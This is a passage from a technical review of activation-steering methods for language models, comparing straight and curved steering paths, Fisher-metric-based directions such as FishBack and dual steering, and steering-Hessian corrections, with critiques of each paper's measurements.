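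The term e^(−E(h)) is large where ordinary activations are common, and a and b are positive constants. Steps are therefore short near the curve and long away from it. Whether the shortest path follows the curve depends on how large this difference is. On the weekday circle, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 1.38 times as long as the straight line. For the arc to become the shorter route, leaving the curve must lengthen the straight line by more than that factor, which requires G to be about 1.9 times as large off the curve as on it. If the difference in G is smaller, the shortest path still cuts across the circle. The experiments used the spline instead of computing this path. The spline would be the shortest path under the density metric if G were large enough off the curve.

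The pullback metric measures a step by its effect on the output:

G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI

J is the Jacobian of the map from activations to outputs, and g is a metric on outputs. For weekdays, only seven independent directions can change the eight probabilities, so the other directions would have zero length without the small constant ε. Fisher information gives another such metric, which one can use to choose a steering direction.

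A pullback metric gives a path through the days in order only if the path is confined to the output curve. Under Hellinger distance alone, the shortest path from full probability on "Monday" to full probability on "Thursday" passes through an even mixture of the two and never puts any probability on "Tuesday". In the video model, Wurgaft and colleagues also tried the unconfined path, and the activations they recovered left the activation curve. Confining the path assumes that intermediate outputs should look like outputs the model gives without steering. The geometry makes this assumption precise, but whether it is appropriate depends on what the user wants.

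### A concept with a real middle

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a numerical quantity whose intermediate values are meaningful, whereas an answer halfway between Monday and Thursday is unlikely to be useful. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predicted distribution for the next number had roughly the same mean and spread as the list. The tokenizer has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so the whole predicted distribution can be read from one set of next-token probabilities.

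As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations formed a smooth, strongly bent curve. Varying the standard deviation at a fixed mean of 500 produced another such curve. The first intervention, meant to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500, added half of the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300 to the final activations. On this straight path, the predicted distribution's spread was far too large by the time its mean reached 500. Following a spline through the centroids kept the spread much closer to 100.

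This failure is surprising at the last layer, because a perfect model would not show it. The log-probability of a number n under a normal distribution is −(n − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging this expression for means of 300 and 700 gives

−(n − 500)²/2σ² + constant

which is exactly the normal distribution with mean 500 and the original spread. If the logits were linear in the activation and the predictions truly normal, the straight path would work perfectly. So the extra spread must come from the rescaling before the logits or from predictions that are not quite normal.

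A bend in the activations can reflect small errors in improbable parts of the output as well as the structure of the concept. When the mean is 300, a normal distribution puts the logit for 700 at 8 below the peak. Halfway along the straight path, 700 should then be 14 per cent as likely as 500. If the model's logit for 700 were only 5 below the peak, and the same held for 300 when the mean is 700, that figure would be 61 per cent.

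Sarfati and colleagues also tracked how the model's predictions changed when the mean of the list jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. The model's own path between the two states therefore leaves the constant-spread curve, as the straight path does, though the two paths may differ. Steering along the curve is appropriate when the goal is a prediction with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, but a wide prediction is not unnatural merely because it lies off that curve.

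Mean and spread together describe a surface that, according to Sarfati and colleagues, can't be reconstructed by adding the two curves. A vector that changes the mean at one spread may not work at another. Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar second coordinate in Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped weekday questions by the number of days to be added. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and each group formed its own circle, with the circles stacked into roughly a cylinder. Moving around one of the first three circles changed the day but kept the uncertainty roughly the same. A single curve fitted to all the questions would average over the different levels of uncertainty.

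Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with probes. They trained a classifier to recognize nine values of the mean, and its accuracy on new activations rose from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last. Its weight vectors changed gradually with the mean, and a probe for one pair of neighbouring values became less accurate on pairs further away. Steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 300 and 700 again distorted the distribution. Combining neighbouring probe vectors to follow the changing direction worked better, but only between means of about 300 and 500.

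### Curved steering from two groups of examples

Splines need examples at many known values, which nobody has for honesty or a desire for power. *Curveball Steering* needs only examples with and without a behaviour, the same data used to compute an ordinary difference-in-means vector. It takes its curve from the overall shape of the activations rather than from an ordering of the behaviour's values.

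The method is based on kernel PCA. Ordinary PCA finds only straight directions. A circle is not straight, but it satisfies the equation x² + y² = 1, which becomes linear if x² and y² are treated as coordinates of their own. Kernel PCA applies PCA to an enlarged space that includes such squares and products. For an activation with 2,048 numbers there are about two million of them, so the method never lists them. It uses the function

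k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ

with p equal to 2 or 3, which gives the dot product of two enlarged vectors directly. The 20 most important directions in the enlarged space then serve as coordinates.

For each new token, steering takes these steps:

1. Compute the 20 coordinates z = φ(h) of the current activation.
2. Add αd, where d is the unit vector from the average of the examples without the behaviour to the average of those with it.
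3. Convert the result back into an activation with an approximate inverse φ⁻¹.
4. Add the residual h − φ⁻¹(φ(h)), which is what the activation loses when it is converted and converted back without steering.

The total change is therefore φ⁻¹(z + αd) − φ⁻¹(z). It depends on z, so the method moves inputs from different regions in different directions and by different distances. With p = 1 the method reduces to linear steering. The residual preserves information that 20 coordinates can't hold, but it also keeps an activation that starts far from the fitted surface about as far from it.

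The inverse has to be approximate because most points in the enlarged space don't correspond to any activation. For artificial data, *Curveball Steering* uses a weighted average of the training points that gives the most weight to points with similar coordinates. For real activations, it describes a form of regression.

The artificial data were two patches on a sphere in 512 dimensions, with a different radius in each test. On small, strongly curved spheres, the kernel method strayed about a third as far from the surface as linear steering did. Part of this result follows from the design, because a weighted average of training points stays within the region they surround at any strength, while a straight push can go past it. The tests also used strengths up to 20 on every sphere, but the radius ranged from 100 down to 0.5 before the points were mapped into 512 dimensions. The same strength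 was a much larger step relative to the smaller spheres. Scaling the strength to the distance between the two patches would show how much of the advantage comes from the curved path itself.

The tests on language models used Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For four behaviours, the table shows the change in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour in a two-option question. For four traits in free-form text, it shows the change in a score from 0 to 100 given by another model.

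| Behaviour or trait | Phi, linear | Phi, kernel | Llama, linear | Llama, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9% | 14.9% | 16% | 47% |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15% | 28% |
| Self-awareness | 0.6% | 25.4% | 14% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 2.1% | 93.4% | 21% | 17% |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
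| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

The kernel method won seven of the eight comparisons on two-option questions. In free-form text it won three, lost four and tied one, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement holds only for the two-option questions. The trait scores also don't measure whether the steered answers were still relevant, which matters because plain steering roughly halved relevance in Bas and Novak's experiments.

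Some of the gains on two-option questions may come from unequal steering strengths. A strength of 1 moves an activation by one unit of activation space in the linear method, but by one unit of a different space in the kernel method. On Phi, linear steering had almost no effect on any of the four behaviours, perhaps because the vector pointed the wrong way or because the push was too small. Comparing the methods when both move activations the same distance in activation space would help to distinguish these explanations. The 93.4 per cent figure for corrigibility also needs checking, because the paper describes the measure both as a change in probability and as a maximum probability. If it is a change, Phi must have given the corrigible answer a probability below 7 per cent before steering.

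*Curveball Steering* attributes its gains to different groups of activations needing different steering vectors. The paper divides the corrigibility activations into clusters and computes a vector for each, and these vectors fall into distinct groups far from the overall average. The answer letter could produce the same pattern. The corrigible answer is A in some pairs of examples and B in others, so subtracting the other answer from the corrigible one gives "corrigible plus A minus B" in some pairs and "corrigible plus B minus A" in the rest. This would also explain why the paper finds clearer groups for the two-option behaviours than for the free-form traits, which have no answer letters. Splitting the pairs by letter before clustering would test this.

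The paper also suggests predicting when the kernel method will help by measuring the correlation between how far the method pushes an activation and how far away the matching example with the behaviour is. In Llama, this correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three behaviours where the kernel method won, and −0.42 for corrigibility, where it lost. It was close to zero for the four traits, of which the kernel method won only on sadness. A low correlation is a plausible warning sign, but the evidence comes from eight concepts in one model.

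### What the distortion ratio measures

*Curveball Steering* says that real activation spaces are curved, and supports this with a measurement of distortion. It trains several variational autoencoders on the activations for each concept. An autoencoder compresses an activation into a short code z and reconstructs the activation from it with a decoder f. The paper then reports the ratio

(length of the shortest path between z₁ and z₂) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

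and treats values far from 1 as evidence against a flat space. The trouble is that the two lengths have different units. The metric for the path is JᵀJ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian, so the top of the fraction is a length in activation space. The bottom is a distance between codes.

If activations lie on a straight line and the decoder moves 10 units along it for each unit of the code, the shortest path between two codes one unit apart has length 10. The ratio is then 10, even though the line has no curvature. Such a mismatch in scale is likely because training pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution whatever the scale of the activations. The appendix gives the same definition and describes no correction for scale.

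A wide range of ratios is not evidence of bending either. If the decoder stretches one direction of a flat plane by 10 and another by 2, the ratio varies from 2 to 10 depending on the direction from one point to the other. Different concepts can also give different ratios because some have more spread-out activations than others.

Dividing by the straight-line distance between the reconstructed activations, ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, would put both lengths in the same units. Apart from small correction terms in the metric, the ratio would then be 1 for a flat surface and larger for a curved one, like the ratio of arc to straight line for the weekdays. Running the same autoencoders on flat artificial data with the same spread would also help, because an imperfect decoder can introduce curvature of its own. The kernel method may still steer better, but the current measurement doesn't show that the four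 behaviours have curved representations or that curvature explains any improvement.

### Learning the path without labels

Oozeer and colleagues want a curved path for concepts like weekdays without labelling each prompt or specifying that the days form a loop. They train an encoder φ that assigns a short code to each activation. The training target for a pair of prompts is the Hellinger distance between the model's two outputs, so activations that lead to similar answers get similar codes. Steering then follows a straight line between codes, which corresponds to a curved path between activations. In the language of metrics, they replace the pullback metric, which is expensive to compute, with the approximation

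G(h) = J(h)ᵀJ(h) + εI

where J is now the encoder's Jacobian. They call the method label-free but not unsupervised, because someone still has to list the tokens that express the concept, such as the seven names of the days.

They tested it on the same four tasks and the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B that Wurgaft and colleagues used. At the end of the path, the target answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as likely as under the better of the two earlier methods. The energy was 12 times lower for weekdays and 2.4 times lower for months, but higher for letters and ages, which have 22 and 91 possible answers. Since the energy doesn't penalize jumps, the low energy for weekdays doesn't show that the path visited the days in order. The advantage appeared only when the encoder received all 4,096 numbers of the activation, not when it received 64 principal components.

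Part of their explanation seems backwards. They say that the encoder compresses directions leading off the activation surface, and that this makes steps in those directions long. But the Jacobian is small along a compressed direction, so steps in that direction have almost no length under the metric. The shortest path can therefore leave the surface while adding little length. A metric learned from outputs controls what the model predicts along the path, but keeping the activations ordinary also requires something like a decoder trained to reproduce them or the density metric.

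### When a straight line is enough

Straight and curved paths between two centroids have the same endpoints, so someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday doesn't need the curve. The same is true for a middle value that has examples. To get a prediction with a mean of 500, one can compute the centroid for 500 and steer straight to it. The curve is useful for values without examples, or for a continuous control that should behave sensibly at every setting.

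Even then, a chain of short straight steps may be nearly as good. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, while the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 from it. Joining neighbouring centroids with straight lines therefore removes most of the error without a spline, and is an obvious baseline for any curved method with ordered examples.

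When steering a behaviour such as sycophancy, the operator usually chooses a moderate strength and has no exact destination in mind. The middle of the path may then be all that matters, and a path that goes wrong there would be a real problem. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that ordinary steering is unreliable and has side effects because it assumes a flat space. But their language-model tests were run at a layer close to the output, on concepts that have a known order and that the model expresses in a single token. Gupta and colleagues found that moving around the weekday ring at layer 2 produces abrupt rather than smooth changes. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal, sycophancy and persuasion remain to be tested, and that the shape of such concepts may be hard to recover from outputs.

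The methods also differ in the data they need:

| Method | Data needed | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Examples of two values, or with and without a behaviour | Reaching a value that has its own examples |
| Spline | Labelled examples of many values, their order, and whether they form a loop | Setting an ordered quantity to values between the examples |
| Kernel PCA | Thousands of examples with and without the behaviour, plus a search for good settings | Behaviours for which different inputs need different pushes |
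| Learned encoder | A list of the concept's tokens and the model's output for each prompt | Concepts with few possible answers and no labels |

Before collecting data for a spline, one can steer in a straight line to the strength the application needs and check the output. If the output is good, a bend elsewhere on the path makes no difference. Otherwise, one can try a vector to the nearest centroid with the desired value, then a separate vector for each group of inputs. A curved method should beat both of these vector methods at the same distance moved, on measures of the wanted behaviour and of damage to the rest of the output.

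## Choosing a direction by its effect on the output

Two steering vectors can change a concept by the same amount but have very different effects on the rest of the output. One way to choose is to find all the vectors that change the concept by a given amount and use the one that changes the model's predictions least. This is fairly simple to calculate at the last layer, because only the softmax lies between the activation and the probabilities. At earlier layers, the calculation must also account for every later layer.

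### The cost of a push at the last layer

A small push δ changes the logit of token i by wᵢ·δ, where wᵢ is the token's stored vector. If the current probabilities are pᵢ, the KL divergence between the old and the new prediction is about ½ δᵀHδ, where

H = Σᵢ pᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ  and  w̄ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ

H is the Fisher information of the softmax, written F earlier. It is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that δᵀHδ is also the variance of the logit changes wᵢ·δ, weighted in the same way. It is therefore zero when δ raises every logit by the same amount, and almost zero when δ changes only the logits of very unlikely tokens. It is large when δ separates the logits of tokens that are currently likely.

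H changes with the prediction, but the causal inner product uses a similar covariance that weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so its correction is the same for every input.

### Dual steering

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from a linear probe β for a concept such as gender. A common way to steer is to add the probe's own weights to the activation, which gives λ + tβ. But a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, and Park and colleagues argue that β belongs with another quantity, the average token vector φ(λ) = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ. They call φ(λ) the dual coordinates of the activation, because it describes the same prediction in another way. Dual steering moves the activation so that

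φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

A small step Δλ changes φ by HΔλ, so each small step of dual steering points along H⁻¹β instead of β.

Park and colleagues illustrate the difference with the words "father", "mother" and "friend". For a numerical example, suppose these are the only possible next tokens, with vectors (−½, 0), (½, 0) and (0, 1), and the probe is (1, 0).

| Push | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
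| None | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Straight, until father and mother are equally likely | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Dual, until father and mother are equally likely | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Either, until their odds are reversed | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The straight push lowers the logit of "father" and raises that of "mother" by the same amount. At the halfway point, "father" has lost most of its probability and "mother" is only beginning to gain, so most of the difference goes to "friend". Dual steering adds a multiple of (1, 0) to φ, whose second coordinate is the probability of "friend", so that probability stays at 0.40. To keep it there, the activation follows a curved path that first lowers the logit of "friend" and then raises it again. In this symmetrical example, both paths reach the same end point.

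Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations λ with the same probe reading β·λ = c, a dual step reaches the one that minimizes D(p₀‖p), the divergence of the steered prediction p from the original p₀. The gradient of this divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, the gradient must be perpendicular to every step that leaves the reading unchanged, so it must be parallel to β, and a dual step changes φ in exactly this direction.

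To conclude that dual steering also preserves the rest of the output, they need two further assumptions. The probe reading must determine the probability of the concept at every activation, and every pair must have the same odds. If "mother" is twice as likely as "father", "aunt" must be twice as likely as "uncle". The divergence then splits into two parts:

m₀ D(concept) + D(everything else)

Here m₀ is the total probability of the paired tokens before steering. The reading fixes the concept part of the change, so minimizing the total change also minimizes the change in everything else.

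The result depends on the order of the two distributions in the divergence. At the halfway point in the example, D(p₀‖p) is 0.37 for dual steering and 0.59 for the straight push, but D(p‖p₀) is 0.82 for dual steering and 0.59 for the straight push, so the ranking flips. The reversed version weights the concept part by the pairs' probability after steering, and moving probability to "friend" lowers that weight. The two versions agree for small steps, but turning "father" into "mother" is not a small step. Most users probably want to keep "friend" at 0.40, and that preference is the real argument for dual steering here.

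The straight path can be better for other purposes. Park and colleagues also used MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images, and moved between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog". Halfway along the straight path, a picture of a black-and-white dog became much more likely than at either end. The dual path mixed the two original distributions.

When the model is very confident, H is nearly singular and dual steering has no usable direction. For example, if only "father" and "uncle" have noticeable probability, the covariance contains almost no information about "mother". Park and colleagues therefore solve (H + αI)v = β with α = 0.005, take a short step along v, recompute H and repeat.

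They tested this on Gemma-3-4B with more than 300 pairs of tokens, for changes such as "maintain" to "maintains" and English to French. In a context ending with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", the straight push made the unrelated word "to" more likely partway through, while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Averaged over the test contexts, dual steering kept the total probability of the pairs steadier and changed the probabilities of other tokens less.

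The size of this advantage depends on the vector one would otherwise add. The main plots use the difference between the average φ of two groups of contexts, which makes a reasonable probe but is a poor vector to add to an activation. When Park and colleagues instead added the ordinary difference-in-means vector in a straight line, the total probability of the pairs also stayed roughly constant for several concepts and the off-target divergence stayed low, though the ranking of the other tokens could still shift considerably. So people who steer with probe weights have more to gain from dual steering than people who already use a difference in means.

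The tests also showed that the assumption about the probe does not strictly hold. Activations on the dual path usually gave the concept a lower probability than ordinary contexts with the same probe reading did. The proof therefore does not guarantee the result for Gemma, though dual steering still did better in the tests.

### Carrying the cost back through the layers

Most people steer at earlier layers. Wang and colleagues extend the calculation to them in *FishBack* with the pullback Fisher metric G. The Jacobian J turns a small push δ into a push of about Jδ at the last layer, so the cost is

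½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

One might expect the nonlinearity of the layers in between to add another term of the same order. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains why it does not: that term is proportional to the slope of the divergence, which is zero before any push. (The steering Hessian, by contrast, does contain such a term, because its loss generally has a slope at the starting point.)

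In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared the divergence predicted by ½ δᵀGδ with the measured divergence in 99 tests on 11 small models at three depths. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The formula is therefore accurate in real models for small enough steps.

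The probe also has to go back through the layers. A push δ changes the reading at the last layer by about β·Jδ, which equals q·δ with q = Jᵀβ. The aim is to minimize ½ δᵀGδ while requiring qᵀδ = ρ, where ρ is the wanted change in the reading. At the minimum, any small extra movement must raise the cost in proportion to what it adds to the reading, so Gδ = νq for some number ν. Solving for δ and choosing ν to meet the requirement gives

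δ = ρ G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q)

G⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists and otherwise ignores directions that have no effect on the prediction. If G is the identity, the formula gives a step along q. At the last layer, J is the identity, and the formula gives the dual direction H⁻¹β.

Let G = diag(100, 1), so that a step along the first coordinate changes the output a hundred times as much, as measured by G, as an equally long step along the second. Let ρ = 1 and q = (1, 1), so that both coordinates contribute equally to the concept.

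| Rule | Step | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, along q | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 12.6 |
| Optimal, along G⁺q | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.495 |

The optimal rule gets almost all of the change in the concept from the coordinate that affects the output less, and it reduces the effect on the output by a factor of 25.5. With q = (1, 0), however, both rules would choose the same step. The optimal rule has an advantage only if the concept's direction combines directions with small and large effects on the output.

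The optimal step is also 40 per cent longer. The formula is only a local approximation, so moving along the second coordinate may have little effect on the output near the starting point but a large effect further out. A small effect on the output also doesn't mean that the new activation resembles ordinary ones.

Wang and colleagues tested long steps in artificial softmax models for which they could compute the exact answer. Typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than the distance at which their theory guarantees the cost estimate, yet the direction had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact optimum. The guarantee is therefore very conservative about direction in these simple models, but a transformer's later layers could behave less regularly.

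### Making the calculation affordable

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small. An activation in Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so building J would require thousands of passes through the later layers at every step. For these models, they instead computed only products of G with a vector u. They moved the activation slightly along u and slightly against it, ran the later layers both times, and used the difference to estimate Ju. They then multiplied the result by H, keeping only the 1,000 most likely tokens, and applied Jᵀ with one backward pass.

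They do this for 70 random vectors. The resulting vectors tend to point along the directions in which G is large, so together they approximately span those directions. They use another 70 products to find how G acts within that span, then extract the 50 directions in which G is largest and its size along each. They report that about three to six of these directions account for most of the variation in G's size, but they estimated this number from the approximation itself.

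By their per-product count, the 140 products take 280 partial forward passes and 140 backward passes for each input. The activation then moves in 30 steps. They keep J fixed, update H and q at each step, and estimate that each step takes about two more partial passes. These counts are for a single next token, so repeating the procedure for every token of a 200-token answer would take more than 50,000 partial forward passes. Adding a stored CAA vector requires no extra passes.

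The approximation keeps the directions with the highest penalties, but the optimal step relies mainly on directions with low penalties. If we kept only the higher-penalty coordinate in the example above, the only available step would be (1, 0), with a penalty of 50. Keeping fifty directions allows far more choice than keeping one, but the solution still can't use most of the lowest-penalty directions among the 4,096.

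Wang and colleagues also modify the direction before applying it, because the solution is sometimes so close to perpendicular to q that reaching the target would take very large steps. They fix the direction's cosine with q at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the 8B models, and use the solution only for the part perpendicular to q. In the example, the optimal step has a cosine of 0.71 with q. Lowering the cosine to 0.5 gives the step (−0.37, 1.37), with a penalty of 7.6. Lowering it to 0.3 raises the penalty to 62, about five times that of the flat rule.

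In the 8B models, the solved direction had a median cosine of 0.68 to 0.87 with q, depending on the layer, so fixing the cosine at 0.5 exaggerates the correction for a typical input. In GPT-2 Small, the medians ranged from 0.13 to 0.45, so 0.3 was closer to the solution. The experiments show how well the modified direction works, which is not quite a test of the optimal one.

### Results on verb forms

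The tests covered three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" and "ran". Wang and colleagues looked for places in web text where the model's three most likely next tokens all belonged to such pairs and together had a probability of at least 0.7. For one verb form in GPT-2 Small, they scanned 165,925 sequences to collect 500 such places and used 50 of them.

They steered each context until the new form had 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the paired tokens' probability. They then compared off-target change at the same level, using only cases in which both methods reached it. This matching is a strength of the design, because a weak intervention would otherwise look harmless just by doing less.

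The measure of off-target change misses probability that moves from the paired tokens to other words, because it removes the paired tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one before computing the KL divergence. In the example with "father", "mother" and "friend", it would be zero for both methods, even though the straight push raised "friend" from 0.40 to 0.72. Wang and colleagues argue that their measure captures the main part of the off-target change because the paired tokens have little probability in their contexts. This conflicts with their selection rule, which requires those tokens to have at least 70 per cent of the probability.

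The table shows the median ratio of the other method's off-target divergence to FishBack's, with the share of cases in which FishBack did better in brackets. The results for the 8B models cover only the early and middle layers.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| Vector from a single pair of prompts | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
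| Same procedure with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best of five existing methods for each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The third row is the best evidence that the metric itself helps, because nothing else in the procedure changes. Switching from CAA to FishBack should give a moderate improvement on average, but a worse result on some inputs, since CAA disturbed the output less in about 30 per cent of cases.

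FishBack also reached its targets more often than CAA on the 8B models. On Llama, FishBack reached at least 98 per cent of them, while CAA reached 56 per cent at the early layer and 62 per cent at the middle one. On Qwen, FishBack reached 68 to 75 per cent, CAA 52 to 55 per cent, and the version with a flat metric only 23 to 36 per cent. The flat version's low rate is odd because it moves along q, which is initially the fastest way to raise the probe reading for a given distance. Wang and colleagues say it advanced too slowly to reach the higher targets within the step budget. Because it missed most targets, the comparison with it on Qwen covers only a minority of cases.

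At the deepest layers tested in the 8B models, about three quarters of the way up, FishBack's gain over the flat version was no longer significant. Each layer had 18 comparisons, covering three verb forms and six alternatives. For Llama, FishBack was significantly better in 10 of them at the middle layer and 1 at the deepest. For Qwen, the count fell from 18 to 2. GPT-2 Small showed no such decline, and FishBack was significantly better in all 18 comparisons at its deepest layer.

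Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to penalties that differ less between directions in deeper layers. If the largest penalty is κ times the smallest, correcting the metric can reduce the penalty by a factor of at most (1 + κ)²/4κ. For κ = 100, this limit is 25.5, the gain in the example above. But in Llama, κ was about 4,000 at the middle layer, where an advantage remained, and 3,900 at the deepest layer, where it had nearly disappeared. Both values would allow a roughly thousandfold gain, so the fall in κ can't explain the difference.

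They also found that, at the deepest layers, the remaining gain was larger on inputs where moving along the concept's direction changed the output more, with correlations of up to 0.50 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen. This fits their account better, though GPT-2 Small showed a negative correlation at its deepest layer, which they don't explain. Fixing the cosine at 0.5 may also contribute, because the solved direction was closest to q at the deepest layers, with median cosines of 0.82 and 0.87, and so was changed most there. Applying the solved direction unmodified would test this.

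Wang and colleagues also showed that the Jacobian matters by using the last-layer matrix H at earlier layers without carrying it back. Off-target divergence was 1.35 to 2.72 times as high as with G on GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times as high on Qwen, but the difference on Llama was not significant. In the 8B models, H hardly changed the direction at the early and middle layers, where the result had a cosine of about 0.95 with q.

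### What "non-Euclidean" shows

Wang and colleagues call the geometry of GPT-2 Small strongly non-Euclidean. At every layer tested, even the best multiple of the identity differs from G by more than 97 per cent, and, as measured by G, a step from a given activation in the most sensitive direction affects the output tens of millions of times as much as an equal step in the least sensitive direction. Such inequality can also occur in a flat space, because it depends on the coordinates.

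In the example with G = diag(100, 1), we can stretch the first coordinate tenfold. Steps of equal length along either coordinate then have the same penalty, q becomes (0.1, 1), and the optimal step is an ordinary step along this new q.

The optimal direction represents the same change to the activations in any coordinates, but the version used in practice may not. Making G invertible requires adding a term such as αI, and the identity matrix measures ordinary length, which depends on the coordinates. Picozzi found that the direction stayed the same under a change of coordinates only if this term was transformed too, and that resetting the term to the identity changed the direction substantially. FishBack adjusts α when all activations are rescaled by the same factor, but not when some directions are stretched more than others. The fixed cosine with q that it uses also depends on the coordinates.

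The question for someone steering a model is how much G changes between inputs. If G and q were the same everywhere, one could compute G⁺q once and add it to every activation, at the same running cost as CAA. Not every change in G would prevent this, because only the relative costs of the directions matter:

| Second input's G | Best step for the second input | Result of averaging with diag(100, 1) |
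|---|---|---|
| diag(200, 2) | (0.01, 0.99) | The same step, optimal for both inputs |
| diag(1, 100) | (0.99, 0.01) | A flat metric, which gives (0.5, 0.5) |

G varies between inputs. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues estimate that the number of directions that matter ranges from 39 to 152 across the middle half of their contexts. This shows that some inputs have more unequal effects across directions than others, but not whether a correction computed on one input would suit another. Picozzi's results suggest that part of the correction can be shared between inputs. He averaged the metric over a set of reference prompts and used the average to compute updates, which also worked on new prompts. These updates disturbed the model's behaviour on the reference prompts less than updates based on ordinary distance did.

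The decisive comparison would use the same q with three metrics: the identity, an average G, and a separate G for each input. Wang and colleagues compared the identity, H, and a separate G, but not an average G. If the average did nearly as well as the separate version, one linear correction could replace the hundreds of extra passes per input. If it did no better than the identity, the local geometry would matter.

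### From one token to a whole answer

Verb forms suit these methods because a list of token pairs defines the concept and a single prediction shows the result, neither of which is true of sycophancy. One could replace the probe with any differentiable score, such as the log-probability of a set of non-sycophantic replies, and use its gradient as q. But it would still be difficult to separate wanted from off-target changes. For example, a more formal tone may alter nearly every word, so penalizing all changes in the predictions would partly penalize the tone itself.

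G also measures only the effect on the next token. Changing an activation at an earlier layer affects the computation for later tokens too, through attention. So a direction with little effect by this measure may still carry information that the model uses three sentences later.

Steering at the last layer avoids this problem, because the computations at later tokens don't use the activation there. But steering can still change which token comes next, and every later prediction depends on that token. Entesari and colleagues analyse this case. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts that the steered model produces. An average divergence of 0.01 per token therefore adds up to 5 over 500 tokens.

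The exact slope of this total has one part for the current token and another for that token's effect on the rest of the answer. Estimating the second part requires sampling many answers and gives noisy results. Entesari and colleagues leave it out and use a Fisher matrix for each position, averaged over texts from the unsteered model. They prove that, for answers of a fixed length, the resulting error in the slope shrinks with the square of the steering vectors' size. This does not guarantee a small error when the vectors are large.

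Their method searches for a separate vector at each position of the answer, using a reward score to guide the search and the Fisher cost to restrain it. They tested it on human-preference and programming tasks with four models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters. It achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, with diversity and coherence similar to those of Best-of-N, which samples many answers and keeps the best one. This is encouraging evidence that a Fisher cost can work on longer text. However, the method runs a new search for each prompt, and the reward is that of the best answer found, so the result is little evidence of how well a fixed vector, computed once and reused, would work.

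Even an accurate divergence for the whole answer would measure only how much probabilities change, without accounting for the consequences. If two synonyms are equally likely and steering shifts them to 60 and 40 per cent, the divergence is 0.020. If steering raises the probability of a dangerous token from 0.01 to 1 per cent and scales the others down to make room, the divergence is only 0.0095. Choosing the direction with the lowest divergence would favour the second change, so a low off-target divergence can't replace separate tests for harmful or false answers.

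## Removing the most sensitive part of a steering vector

FishBack recalculates its direction for every input, which takes hundreds of extra passes through the later layers. Azizi and colleagues propose correcting the steering vector once and reusing it. They look for the directions in which a small change to the vector changes the model's behaviour most sharply, and subtract the vector's component in those directions. This takes less than two minutes per layer on one graphics processor, and steering with the corrected vector requires no extra computation.

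### The steering Hessian

The method has five steps:

1. Build an ordinary difference-in-means vector v, in their tests from 20 pairs of examples.
2. Choose a token that signals the wanted behaviour when it comes first in the answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment or "Actually" for correcting a misconception. The loss is −log p of that token, averaged over 12 prompts.
3. Estimate how the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to v, acts on a vector u. The full matrix has at least 12 million entries, so they never write it out. They move v slightly forwards and backwards along u, compute the slope of the loss at both points, and use the difference.
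4. Repeat this 40 times with the Lanczos algorithm, which finds approximate eigenvectors from such products. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor.
5. Take the 15 eigenvectors e₁, …, e₁₅ whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and subtract the part of v that lies along them:

v_cleaned = v − Σᵢ (eᵢ·v) eᵢ

The 15 eigenvectors are the sharp directions, and step 5 is called sharp removal. The flat directions are the 15 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

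The steering Hessian is closely related to the metric G used by FishBack:

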